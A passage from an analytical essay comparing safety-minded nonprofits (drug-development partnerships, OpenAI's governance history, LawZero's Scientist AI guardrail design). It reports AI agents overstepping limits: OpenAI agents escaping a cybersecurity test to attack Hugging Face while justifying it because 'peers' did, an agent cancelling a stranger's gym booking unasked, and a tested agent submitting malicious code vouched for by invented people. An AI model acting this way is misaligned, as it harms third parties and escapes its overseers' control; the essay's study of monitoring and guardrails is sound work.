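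Paromomycin lost its buyers in India, and OneWorld Health separately ran short of funding. More money would have kept the organisation going for longer, but it would not have made Indian doctors prefer three weeks of injections to one infusion. Sales could not have covered its costs either. If all 24,000 patients had paid the full $20, they would have brought in $480,000. The San Francisco Public Press reported an annual budget of $25 million, so that would have covered about one week. A nonprofit that sells drugs cheaply to poor patients will keep needing new grants, however good the drugs are.

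### Why the published success lists overstate the odds

PATH's *Keeping the Promise* counts 66 new products since 2010 and more than 375 in development. To estimate a new project's chances, a donor would also need to know how many projects the partnerships abandoned. The same 66 successes would mean a success rate of about one in four if the partnerships had abandoned 200 projects, but about one in ten if they had abandoned 600.

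Approval is also a poor measure of use. The report presents 12 case studies under a heading about "significant breakthroughs". They include MenAfriVac, which had reached about 340 million people; the dapivirine ring, which no African country had yet introduced; and IAVI, which had no approved vaccine. The report states the individual facts honestly, and the ring's case study includes both of its disappointing trial results, but a reader who only counts the breakthroughs will get the wrong impression.

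Independent researchers have often had to start from what the partnerships publish about themselves. Vieira and colleagues warn that their table of products relies on the partnerships' websites and has not been independently verified. The ring is in the table because of its European regulatory opinion. IAVI is absent because it had no product to list. OneWorld Health is absent too, and paromomycin appears only in combinations credited to DNDi, which was still operating and had a website. Surveys have a similar bias, since an organisation that has closed can't answer questions about what its failures cost.

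Partnerships depend on donors, who like both to hear about success and to report it. The Skoll Foundation, which gave Hale an award, describes the merger with PATH as OneWorld Health's "path to scale" and leaves out the layoffs. According to the article in Scientific American, PATH still called the artemisinin project a success in a 2016 statement, citing steadier prices and an adequate supply. Prashant Yadav, who studies the malaria drug market, agreed that the project had helped somewhat, but gave most of the credit to steady demand and long-term purchasing contracts.

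Chin's estimate that paromomycin had saved about 20,000 lives could be right only if more than 80 percent of the roughly 24,000 patients treated by 2012 would otherwise have died. Many could have had a different treatment, although some surely would have died without paromomycin, especially in Sudan, where other drugs were hard to get.

These three cases can't be used to estimate the missing failure rate, since they were chosen because they went wrong. A fair estimate would take every project the partnerships started in a given year and count how many patients each had reached 15 years later. In 2019, Navarro's review listed the lack of an up-to-date analysis of successes and failures as one of the gaps in the research.

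## OpenAI: a nonprofit lab that reached the frontier

OneWorld Health ran out of money and became a programme of a larger charity. OpenAI ran short of money too, but it could offer investors a chance of enormous profits, and their capital turned it into a frontier lab. On paper, the nonprofit that started it still controls the company, which investors valued at $852 billion in 2026.

### What the founders promised

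OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a nonprofit research company. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and companies were hiring many of the best researchers. The founders wanted a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They encouraged staff to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs, and Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, was an adviser.

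Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud business and other donors committed $1 billion to OpenAI. But OpenAI had raised only $130 million by 2019, according to Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. Musk put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so he may have supplied nearly 30 percent of the total.

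OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised in the charter to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get the rest of the field to adopt that research. Unlike an ordinary company, it also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

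OpenAI put the promise in writing, but it was hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close and safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Such agreements between competitors might also carry the antitrust risk that Felstead describes. The promise was in tension with another part of the charter, where OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying at the cutting edge soon cost more than donors would give.

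### Raising capital under a cap

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it was creating a company to raise the money. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, as Vanian (2019) reported for Fortune.

Altman was right about the scale. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. At that rate, the $130 million would have lasted nine or ten days, and the full $1 billion about ten weeks.

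In the new structure, the nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled a partnership called OpenAI LP. Employees and early investors held stakes in the partnership alongside the nonprofit. An operating company beneath the partnership took $1 billion from Microsoft in July 2019.

OpenAI capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion, and reported worries that the profits were "limited" in name only. That criticism would be fair for an ordinary successful start-up, but the cap was meant for the case where AGI made OpenAI worth vastly more than any existing company. OpenAI later argued that the cap removed the temptation to chase unlimited value and risk releasing something catastrophic.

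The nonprofit was supposed to keep control because its directors chose their own successors and investors could not sue them for neglecting profits. The operating company warned investors that it might never make a profit and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also kept the right to refuse to license any particular technology to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2019).

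But the nonprofit had little of its own besides these legal rights. Its employees moved to the company and received a financial interest in its success. In 2022 the nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets. Its directors were part-time, and Wiblin doubted that it had meaningful staff to represent it separately from the business.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

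The board had the legal power to fire Altman. But if it had refused to take him back, it might have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, while those who left did the same work at Microsoft, which answers to ordinary shareholders. The firing would then have made the nonprofit's mission harder to achieve. Chan Loui points out that the employees who wanted Altman back had an interest in the for-profit company, and that few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit.

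The directors are partly to blame because they never adequately explained their decision. If they had published convincing evidence of danger, they might have kept more of the staff on their side. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, also caution against dismissing nonprofit control because of one crisis. Foundations own many businesses in Denmark, and studies generally find that such companies do as well financially as others, often with somewhat less risk. Less research has examined whether they do more good. The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect, since a mature company that funds its own growth has less need to please new investors.

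### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received shares and become a separate philanthropy. According to Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who opposed the change, the philanthropy's programmes would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general because states supervise how charities use their assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. Nonprofits and labour leaders had also petitioned Bonta, and OpenAI accused them of "serious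 misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

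| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26 percent, plus more shares if the price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board governs it | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Safety decisions | Nonprofit's board has the last word | Directors may consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |

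McDonnell and Rozenshtein had predicted that public benefit status alone would be cosmetic, so the extra conditions matter. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or create other shares that can elect directors.

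The nonprofit got much more than OpenAI had originally offered, but it also gave up a lot. Removing the profit cap ended its claim to almost all the profits if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The rule about considering only the mission does not cover ordinary business decisions, such as how much computing power to buy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, nearly twice the value of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI needs to keep selling its products to pay bills of that size.

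Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defends the new arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He argues that the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have for good causes. Chan Loui had taken the opposite view a year earlier, arguing that the nonprofit mattered because it was inside the company doing the work, and that money could not really compensate it for losing that position. The attorneys general seem to have agreed with her at least in part, since they insisted on control as well as shares for the nonprofit. Like Gilead in Malaysia, OpenAI made concessions to governments that had the legal power to obstruct it.

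### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had by then founded a competing AI company, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

The jury answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its donors. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge told his lawyers there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). Unless the appeal succeeds, the agreements with California and Delaware remain the most important legal check on how the company uses its charitable origins.

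### How the nonprofit has used its powers

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. It had caused other delays by asking for more information, and he reported no resistance from the company. Delays cost a frontier lab sales, so this is fairly good evidence that the committee has some power. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed how long the delays lasted and what the committee was worried about.

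Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the rest of the agreement in September and found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, but had not done so by September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that ensures safety.

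An incident that July tested this arrangement. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company's system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

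The committee has authority over how models are developed as well as released, so these decisions fell within its remit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The advocates behind the September review are not neutral, but they are right that a few part-time directors would struggle to catch such a problem without their own staff.

The Foundation is much better equipped to give money away. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which gives the value of its holdings at the end of 2025. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, though it received its shares only in October. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, nearly double what all the drug partnerships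 together received in 2018.

Almost all of that wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. If Kolter's committee halted an important release, the Foundation's endowment could lose billions in value. The agreement forbids directors to consider that loss in safety decisions, but they will still know about it.

OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, which would add public shareholders. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes an analyst who saw few other sources for the enormous capital OpenAI needs. The Foundation could keep its right to appoint directors after a listing. It would have to give California 21 days' notice if it agreed to weaken that right.

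OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival is still formally in force. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because its new statement of principles that April did not mention the promise. But the charter containing the promise remains on OpenAI's website, and the company's agreement with California requires it to publish the charter. The new principles also say that OpenAI may need to work with other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

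Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, competitors at about the same level must be close too, and the situation the charter describes could arise soon. OpenAI could still answer that it is ahead, or that none of its rivals is safety-conscious enough. It has said little publicly about how it would decide.

### The safety practices that spread

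The safety method that other labs most clearly adopted from OpenAI dates from its years as a pure nonprofit. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human preferences, because they wanted to give it goals that people cannot easily write down. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and its predictions become the reward that trains the system. The researchers used about 900 choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

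OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used this approach to train ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Anthropic adopted versions of it.

Few nonprofit ideas have spread so completely through an industry, but companies gave up almost nothing by adopting this one, since a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell. OpenAI also deserves only part of the credit, because DeepMind helped invent the method and any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have needed something similar. OpenAI probably brought its use in language models forward by a few years at most. The method does make models safer, but only partly, because a model that learns to please people can also learn to flatter them or to sound right when it is wrong.

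Staged release had less lasting influence. In February 2019, a month before it created its company, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months while watching for misuse, and found no strong evidence of any. By August, two young computer scientists had built their own copy of the largest version with about $50,000 of computing, so the delay could not have held back a determined imitator for long.

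Few developers copied this method of publishing a model's weights in steps. Many companies let selected testers use a model before everyone else, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. But keeping weights private also protects their revenue, so it is weak evidence that they learned caution from GPT-2. The charter had predicted that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. Once OpenAI had products to protect, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was withholding work for safety or for commercial reasons.

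### The race after ChatGPT

OpenAI's largest effect on other labs came from a product, ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had outside investors by then, but the nonprofit still controlled the company. Google had been working on a similar chatbot, LaMDA, since at least 2021 but had kept it to limited trials. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a public competitor, Bard. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI and put OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI labs.

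ChatGPT influenced Google through competition, and far more strongly than ravidasvir influenced Gilead. A small lab released a product that customers wanted, and one of the richest companies in the world changed its plans within weeks. But ChatGPT pushed Google to release sooner, whereas a safety-focused alternative is supposed to push companies to be more careful.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that the race would have started anyway. Google could respond so fast only because it already had the technology, and some company would probably have launched a popular chatbot within a year or two. The same argument limits OpenAI's credit for training from human feedback, since in both cases OpenAI made something happen earlier.

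The extra competition seems to have outweighed the benefit of human feedback, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Human feedback gave every lab a partial solution to one safety problem, but the race also gave them a reason to hurry, which left less time to solve the others.

### Lost to capital, or irrelevant without it?

Critics think OpenAI came to put its investors' interests ahead of its mission. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that the whole enterprise has functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. OpenAI's 2024 attempt to end nonprofit control and its 2025 removal of the profit cap both support this view. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, which supports the view to a lesser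 degree.

Some reply that if OpenAI had relied on donations, it would have had no influence to lose. Wiblin is critical of the later restructuring, but he and Chan Loui think a donation-funded OpenAI would have become irrelevant because it could not have paid to train frontier models. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that one lab's caution does little good if its competitors go ahead anyway. In their view, a nonprofit lab can keep up only by becoming more like those competitors, which weakens the reason for its special structure.

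The reply is clearly right that donations of $130 million over about three years could not have paid for frontier models. But the claim that only frontier models bring influence goes too far, because OpenAI helped develop training from human feedback while it was funded by donations. The strongest objection is that other companies took the method seriously only after expensive products had shown its value. But a nonprofit could have published the research and let a company with more money prove that it worked. With less money, OpenAI would also have been less able to start a race.

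OpenAI could also have chosen a position between these two, taking investors' money in 2019 but giving the nonprofit its own safety staff and enough money to hire independent advisers. That would have cost very little compared with Microsoft's first billion. It might not have saved the board in 2023, but the directors would have had people to help them gather evidence and make their case. FIND's experience with Cepheid suggests that such terms are easiest to get before the money changes hands. By the time the attorneys general secured staff and resources for the nonprofit in 2025, the company was worth about $500 billion.

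Even if one lab had better terms, it would still compete with companies that have no such restrictions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore suggest that governments could favour labs with strong nonprofit control, through public contracts or lighter regulation, or even allow only such labs to develop AI. They also warn that their proposal could lead regulators to watch a lab less closely because its structure seems reassuring, when nobody yet knows whether that structure makes the lab safer.

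## LawZero: building an AI without goals of its own

OpenAI took on investors because donations could not keep it at the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, an early adviser to OpenAI, has given the Montreal nonprofit LawZero a narrower aim. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what is true and what is likely to happen without having goals of its own. The system would first be used to check what other companies' AI agents are about to do.

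### From a proposal to a lab

Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Bengio (2026) admits to playing down colleagues' warnings for a long time, until ChatGPT came out, and urges safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. In 2023 Bengio proposed in the Journal of Democracy that independent nonprofit labs, overseen by several governments, should develop defences against dangerous AI. Such labs could do research that companies had little reason to fund, and no single company or government would control the results.

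Bengio and a dozen colleagues published an outline of Scientist AI in February 2025. LawZero began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and became a separate nonprofit corporation that May, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It launched in June with about 15 staff and US$30 million from donors. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, gives the launch funding as $40 million, which is about the same amount if that figure is in Canadian dollars.

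In August 2025 the Gates Foundation, long the biggest funder of the drug partnerships, gave LawZero a grant to develop safety tests and algorithms. LawZero (2025) added that Scientist AI might also help with drug discovery. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero did not disclose the amount but had by then raised a total of more than US$35 million. The grant was therefore probably no more than about $5 million. LawZero also lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its main donors.

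The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that the Canadian government then promised support, though LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and test the core parts of Scientist AI.

The largest sum is the C$300 million in joint funding that Canada and Germany announced on 16 September 2026. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, treats the whole amount as secured, but LawZero (2026) writes "up to" C$300 million, so the final figure may be smaller. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, which LawZero is arranging with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

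### LawZero's budget and a frontier lab's

C$300 million is roughly US$215 million, at 72 American cents to the Canadian dollar. That would be about $72 million a year over three years, or $43 million a year over five. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion a year at that rate. LawZero's annual budget would therefore equal about 0.06 to 0.1 percent of what Anthropic alone spends. Even the drug partnerships had a larger share, 0.3 percent, of all the money spent on drug research worldwide.

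Much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, and LawZero has none, so a comparison with research spending alone is more favorable to LawZero. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. LawZero's yearly funding would be about 1 percent of that, though the OpenAI figure is now two years old.

### The problem LawZero wants to solve

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design of Scientist AI and argue that it would be safe. They trace much of today's dangerous AI behaviour to two stages of training. In pre-training, a model can pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive, from people's writing. Post-training then rewards it for pleasing whoever judges its answers, so it learns to seek a favourable reaction as well as to be right. Together, these stages may leave a model with goals that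 nobody chose.

That diagnosis fits some cases less well than others. In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it. The agent was pursuing its user's goal by bad means, so having no hidden goals would not have been enough to stop it. Something also had to check the action before it took effect.

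### Recording claims as claims

LawZero wants to train Scientist AI on the same kinds of sources as an ordinary language model, but to rewrite them first, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. If a company's website states that its product is safe, the training record becomes "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true whether or not the product is safe. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a certain person said hello.

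The system receives only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as plain facts. By default, it receives everything else as a claim, with the source and date attached. It could learn that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and still give that claim almost no chance of being true.

### Estimating what is true

The central part of the system, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. The target of its training is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior:

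P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D_n is the collection of n training records. P_0 is a starting set of beliefs that gives weight to a vast range of possible explanations of the world, with more weight on simpler ones. The training records then shift weight towards the explanations that would have made them likely.

If a hundred websites report that a drug works, the drug may work, or all hundred may have copied one press release. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possibilities like these, and the Predictor estimates how probable each is and averages over several sets of them. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possibilities. This is how the Predictor learns to estimate facts, even though most of its records only show what people said. People can also inspect the reasoning recorded in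 the proposals.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in the limited sense that its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects they will have, though it can still be wrong.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The makers of a system that forecasts bank failures might keep whichever version proves most accurate after release. A version that predicts a failure could start a panic that makes the bank fail. The makers would then be rewarding that version for causing the failure it predicted.

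LawZero's design forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Each training run uses a fixed set of records, and later events can enter a future run only as ordinary new records. The Predictor can treat the release of its own answer as one more event with consequences, so it could still foresee that its forecast would cause a panic, but training would not reward it for causing the panic.

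Bengio and colleagues define this condition, which they call consequence-invariance, by swapping futures that looked equally likely beforehand. If the swap makes no difference to the Predictor, it has no preference between those futures. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast can influence the direction. Let b(z) be the forecast chance of moving up from z, minus one half. For swapping up and down to make no difference, b(−z) must equal −b(z), so b(0) must be 0. A Predictor steering the number to 5 would have to push it upwards from zero, which the condition rules out.

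It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is the only target the swap doesn't change. So consequence-invariance rules out many hidden goals but not all. The example also assumes a Predictor that meets the condition exactly, but one still in training will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask only that the training process be neutral, and they admit this would be hard to verify from outside.

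### Blocking risky outputs

The Predictor only estimates probabilities. Ordinary software around it, which people can audit, decides what to do with them. Before the system releases an answer or lets an agent act, the guardrail asks the Predictor for two numbers: the chance of a specified harm if the system goes ahead, p₁, and the chance if it holds back, p₀. It then compares their log-odds:

score = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

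A negative result counts as zero. If the score reaches a threshold that the designers have chosen, the guardrail blocks the output.

If a harm has a 2 percent chance of occurring when the system acts and a 0.1 percent chance when it abstains, the log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9. The score is the difference, about 3.0, which means acting makes the odds of harm roughly 20 times higher. A guardrail would block the action if its threshold were 2 but allow it if the threshold were 4.

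| Chance of harm if it acts | Chance if it abstains | Score | Result at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Block |
| 0.002% | 0.0001% | 3.0 | Block |
| 60% | 50% | 0.4 | Allow |

Because the score depends on the ratio between the odds, the rule is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. That makes sense for catastrophes, where an action that raises the risk from one in a million to 20 in a million is worth stopping. But the rule works poorly when a situation is already dangerous, because it would permit an action that adds ten percentage points of risk. Designers would need a different threshold or a second rule for those situations.

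The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, which would be wrong for a system that warns people about gas leaks. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Four actions that each score 1.5 would all be allowed under a threshold of 2. If their effects on the log-odds added, they would raise a 0.1 percent chance of harm to about 29 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk from everything the system does, but they assume that an ideal Predictor with a guardrail would stay within it. Anyone who deployed the system would have to show that it stays within that limit.

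### The safety theorem

No real Predictor would match the ideal exactly. Bengio and colleagues want to know how likely training is to produce a dangerous one, meaning a Predictor that would push the total risk of a specified harm over the limit even with its guardrail switched on. Their theorem puts a ceiling on that probability at every step of training:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

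If we sort all the Predictors that could exist before training into groups with similar error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

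The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. The theorem gives no protection if their product is greater than one.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users, with 100 critical moments each. Its guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies, always in the dangerous direction. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000.

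They describe that number as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration leaves out the most worrying possibility, that the mistakes have a common cause. A Predictor that had never learned how slowly psychological harm develops might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. They allow for something like this in the appendix, where they say the argument weakens if training barely penalises the dangerous errors. A sceptic would mainly want to know how often that happens, which is an empirical question.

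They argue that C should be small because training never takes consequences into account, so nothing guides it towards dangerous Predictors, though it could still drift towards them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

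For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal, so the system will be safe if the ideal Predictor and its guardrail are safe. This argument needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't show that any Predictor LawZero could afford to train would be safe.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, agents built on top of it, or several Predictors interacting. The result also depends on people specifying the right harm to guard against, which the researchers call a very difficult question. They leave most work on deceptive queries for later, but expect contextualisation to provide some protection. They reason that the system would record a command hidden in a web page as something the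 page's author wrote, and would have no reason to obey it.

The theorem's most important exclusion in practice is probably unintentional error. The theorem doesn't apply if the Predictor misses a danger because it had too little data or computing power, but the victims are no better off than if it had deceived them. Frontier agents keep finding methods that their makers didn't foresee, so a guardrail may fail more often because it lacks information than because it has hidden goals.

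Another gap is at the start of the process, where Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but supply no finished algorithm for it. Deciding which records should count as facts is harder than labelling most text as somebody's claim, which sounds manageable. If a laboratory invents its measurements and the system files them as direct observations, the system will treat false data as true. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking data quality and using more caution when the labelling is uncertain.

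Another long-standing worry is that a capable model might contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. A Predictor could in principle hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's sentences. Bengio and colleagues think their design reduces this problem but does not solve it. They argue that a secretly scheming Predictor would still have to make the coordinated errors they consider very rare, so their answer again depends on R.

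### No trained system yet

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is a theoretical paper, with no trained Predictor or test results. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's researchers have also run experiments on existing language models, including one on whether models notice noise added to their internal workings, but these did not test Scientist AI.

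No company appears to have announced that it uses Scientist AI or has agreed to try it. NVIDIA's gift supports the research but is not adoption. There is nothing to install yet, so it would be unfair to count the lack of adoption as a failure. So far, LawZero can have influenced frontier labs only through its ideas, and there is no clear sign that any lab has changed its methods because of them.

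### Guardrail or replacement

A company could keep its own agents and have Scientist AI check their actions, or replace those agents with systems built around Scientist AI.

LawZero is starting with the guardrail. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as a check on models that companies already run, and Be Giant names Claude and Gemini as examples. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or opens a new weakness. The surrounding software would then allow the installation, request more checks or a person's approval, or block it. Lu and Bengio want this to be one of several layers, alongside limits on what an agent can reach and monitoring that it cannot detect.

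A separate checker is appealing because an agent under pressure to finish a task is a poor judge of its own conduct. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that hacking outside systems went beyond its instructions, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." A Predictor without the goal of finishing the task would not have the same incentive to excuse the hacking.

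The guardrail also avoids a difficulty that DNDi had with ravidasvir, which patients could take only with a drug whose patents Gilead owned. Scientist AI would evaluate an agent's proposed actions, so a business that uses Claude or Gemini could in principle add it without access to the model's internals. The same Predictor could check for different harms. A bank might install it to stop an agent from deleting records and, at little extra cost, also use it to check for help with a biological weapon. That could ease the problem that customers will pay to prevent everyday accidents but not rare catastrophes.

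But several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during model tests, where only the testers could have installed a guardrail. OpenAI was not running its own monitoring system on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters turned off to measure what the agents could do. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project and invented fake people to vouch for it. A better guardrail would not have helped in either case if the testers had left it off too. LawZero would have to change the labs' procedures as well as offer them a tool.

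Replacing existing models with a Predictor would require far more of companies. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could keep all the predictive power of an ordinary language model, using the same kind of network, data and computing, though they have not tested this. But a lab that switched would have to stop training the model itself by trial and error on real tasks, because this rewards the model for the effects of its actions. Labs train this way because it makes agents more capable, and few would stop while their rivals continued.

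Scientist AI may be able to replace existing models more easily in work that needs answers more than actions, such as forecasting or choosing which compounds to test. That would be useful, and the Gates Foundation's interest suggests some demand, but replacing models in this kind of work would do little to make frontier labs' agents safer.

### Can LawZero afford it, and in time?

The most obvious objection is that LawZero has too little money and has started too late. A nonprofit can often save money by building on a model that someone else has trained and released. LawZero's design rules this out for the finished Predictor, because the borrowed model's training data would not have been sorted into facts and claims. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a single attempt could use up the whole Canadian and German contribution.

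LawZero doesn't necessarily need a leading system. A checker can sometimes be weaker than the system it checks, just as an auditor doesn't need to be able to run the company. In the gym case, the guardrail would only have needed to recognize that cancelling a stranger's booking harms the stranger. An attack that uses a previously unknown software flaw would be much harder to judge, and a guardrail that can't interpret the agent's actions must either block much useful work or let dangerous actions through.

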